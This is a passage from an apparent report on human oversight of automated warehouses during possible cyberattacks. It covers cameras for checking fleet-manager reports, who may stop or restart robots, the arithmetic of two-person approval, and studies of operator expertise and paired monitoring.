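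Most hand scanners check items against the WMS, so hand scanning usually isn't an independent check, even though a person does it. Glasses that project stock data over the real shelves would have the same weakness and could also hide real objects. *ARTOO-DARTU* (2026) concluded that such displays improve work with a robot only if workers can still see the real objects that matter to the task. The study used a game-like version of warehouse work with one robot, and its participants weren't warehouse workers.

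Separate cameras are the quickest way for an operator who can't leave the control room to check the fleet manager's reports. They can show whether a robot is where it's reported to be and whether an aisle reported as blocked is really blocked. Nobody can watch them effectively all night, so they're better used to answer a particular question.

### Who may stop the site

Letting many people stop work saves time, which matters most when the harm can't be undone. A site that ships 20,000 boxes over 24 hours sends out about 140 every ten minutes. If the labels are false, about 140 more mislabeled boxes leave for every ten minutes spent looking for a manager, while a mistaken ten-minute stop only delays about that many.

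In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people each watched one simulated robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

The difference is probably less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis appears to treat the 108 runs as independent although each person did four. If the difference holds in warehouses, new staff will cause more unnecessary stops, and experienced staff may be slower to suspect an attack that looks like an ordinary robot malfunction.

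A reasonable arrangement lets more people make the smaller, less disruptive stops. Anyone can stop a vehicle, a technician can close a zone, and the shift manager or a named deputy can stop the site. The security team can cut outside connections without asking permission if the site has practised running on local control. A manager who suspects misrouting can also hold the trucks while the robots keep working, until the dock fills up.

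The insurer FM Global listed inadequate procedures for shutting down automation as a fire risk in dense robotic storage. Rodríguez García and colleagues present this as a lesson from the Ocado fire at Andover and say that the grid kept running while the fire spread. The article they cite for both points was published in April 2018, ten months before the fire. The warning about shutdown procedures is still useful, but the claim about the grid needs a better source.

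### Who may restart it

Restarting robots is less urgent than stopping them, and a mistaken restart can put an attacker back in control. If two people must approve a restart, or a bulk change such as new addresses on hundreds of orders, an attacker needs more than one stolen password. This works only if the approvers have separate accounts and devices and staff don't share logins.

A second approver may also catch honest mistakes, if they really look. Cymek gives the ideal case. If each person catches 70% of errors and they work independently, two people catch

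1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

If seeing the first approver's approval leads the second to catch only 40% of the errors the first missed, the share of errors they catch together falls to 82%. The second approver should therefore check a few of the changed orders against the customers' originals before seeing the first approver's decision.

Other research found less benefit from having two people watch the same thing at the same time. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In a simulated chemical plant, each member of a pair checked the automation less than someone working alone, and in one study the pair's combined checks hardly exceeded one person's. A second operator may therefore add less protection by watching the same screens than by checking the warehouse floor.

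Requiring a second person to approve each restart slows recovery. If a site restarts in ten zones and the second approver takes 15 minutes to respond each time, the approvals take two and a half hours. If both people are on site and each approval takes two minutes, they take 20 minutes. The operator could require both people to approve the first zone and any changed settings, then let one person restart the remaining zones if the first has run without errors.

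Ordinary jams shouldn't need approval from two people, or technicians would spend the day waiting for signatures. The two-person rule can start when the security team reports an intruder or when stops rise well above normal. By then the company may have blocked every account, as Askul did when it reset its passwords, so neither approver may be able to log in. A printed form with two signatures and a phone call to a number kept on paper would still work.
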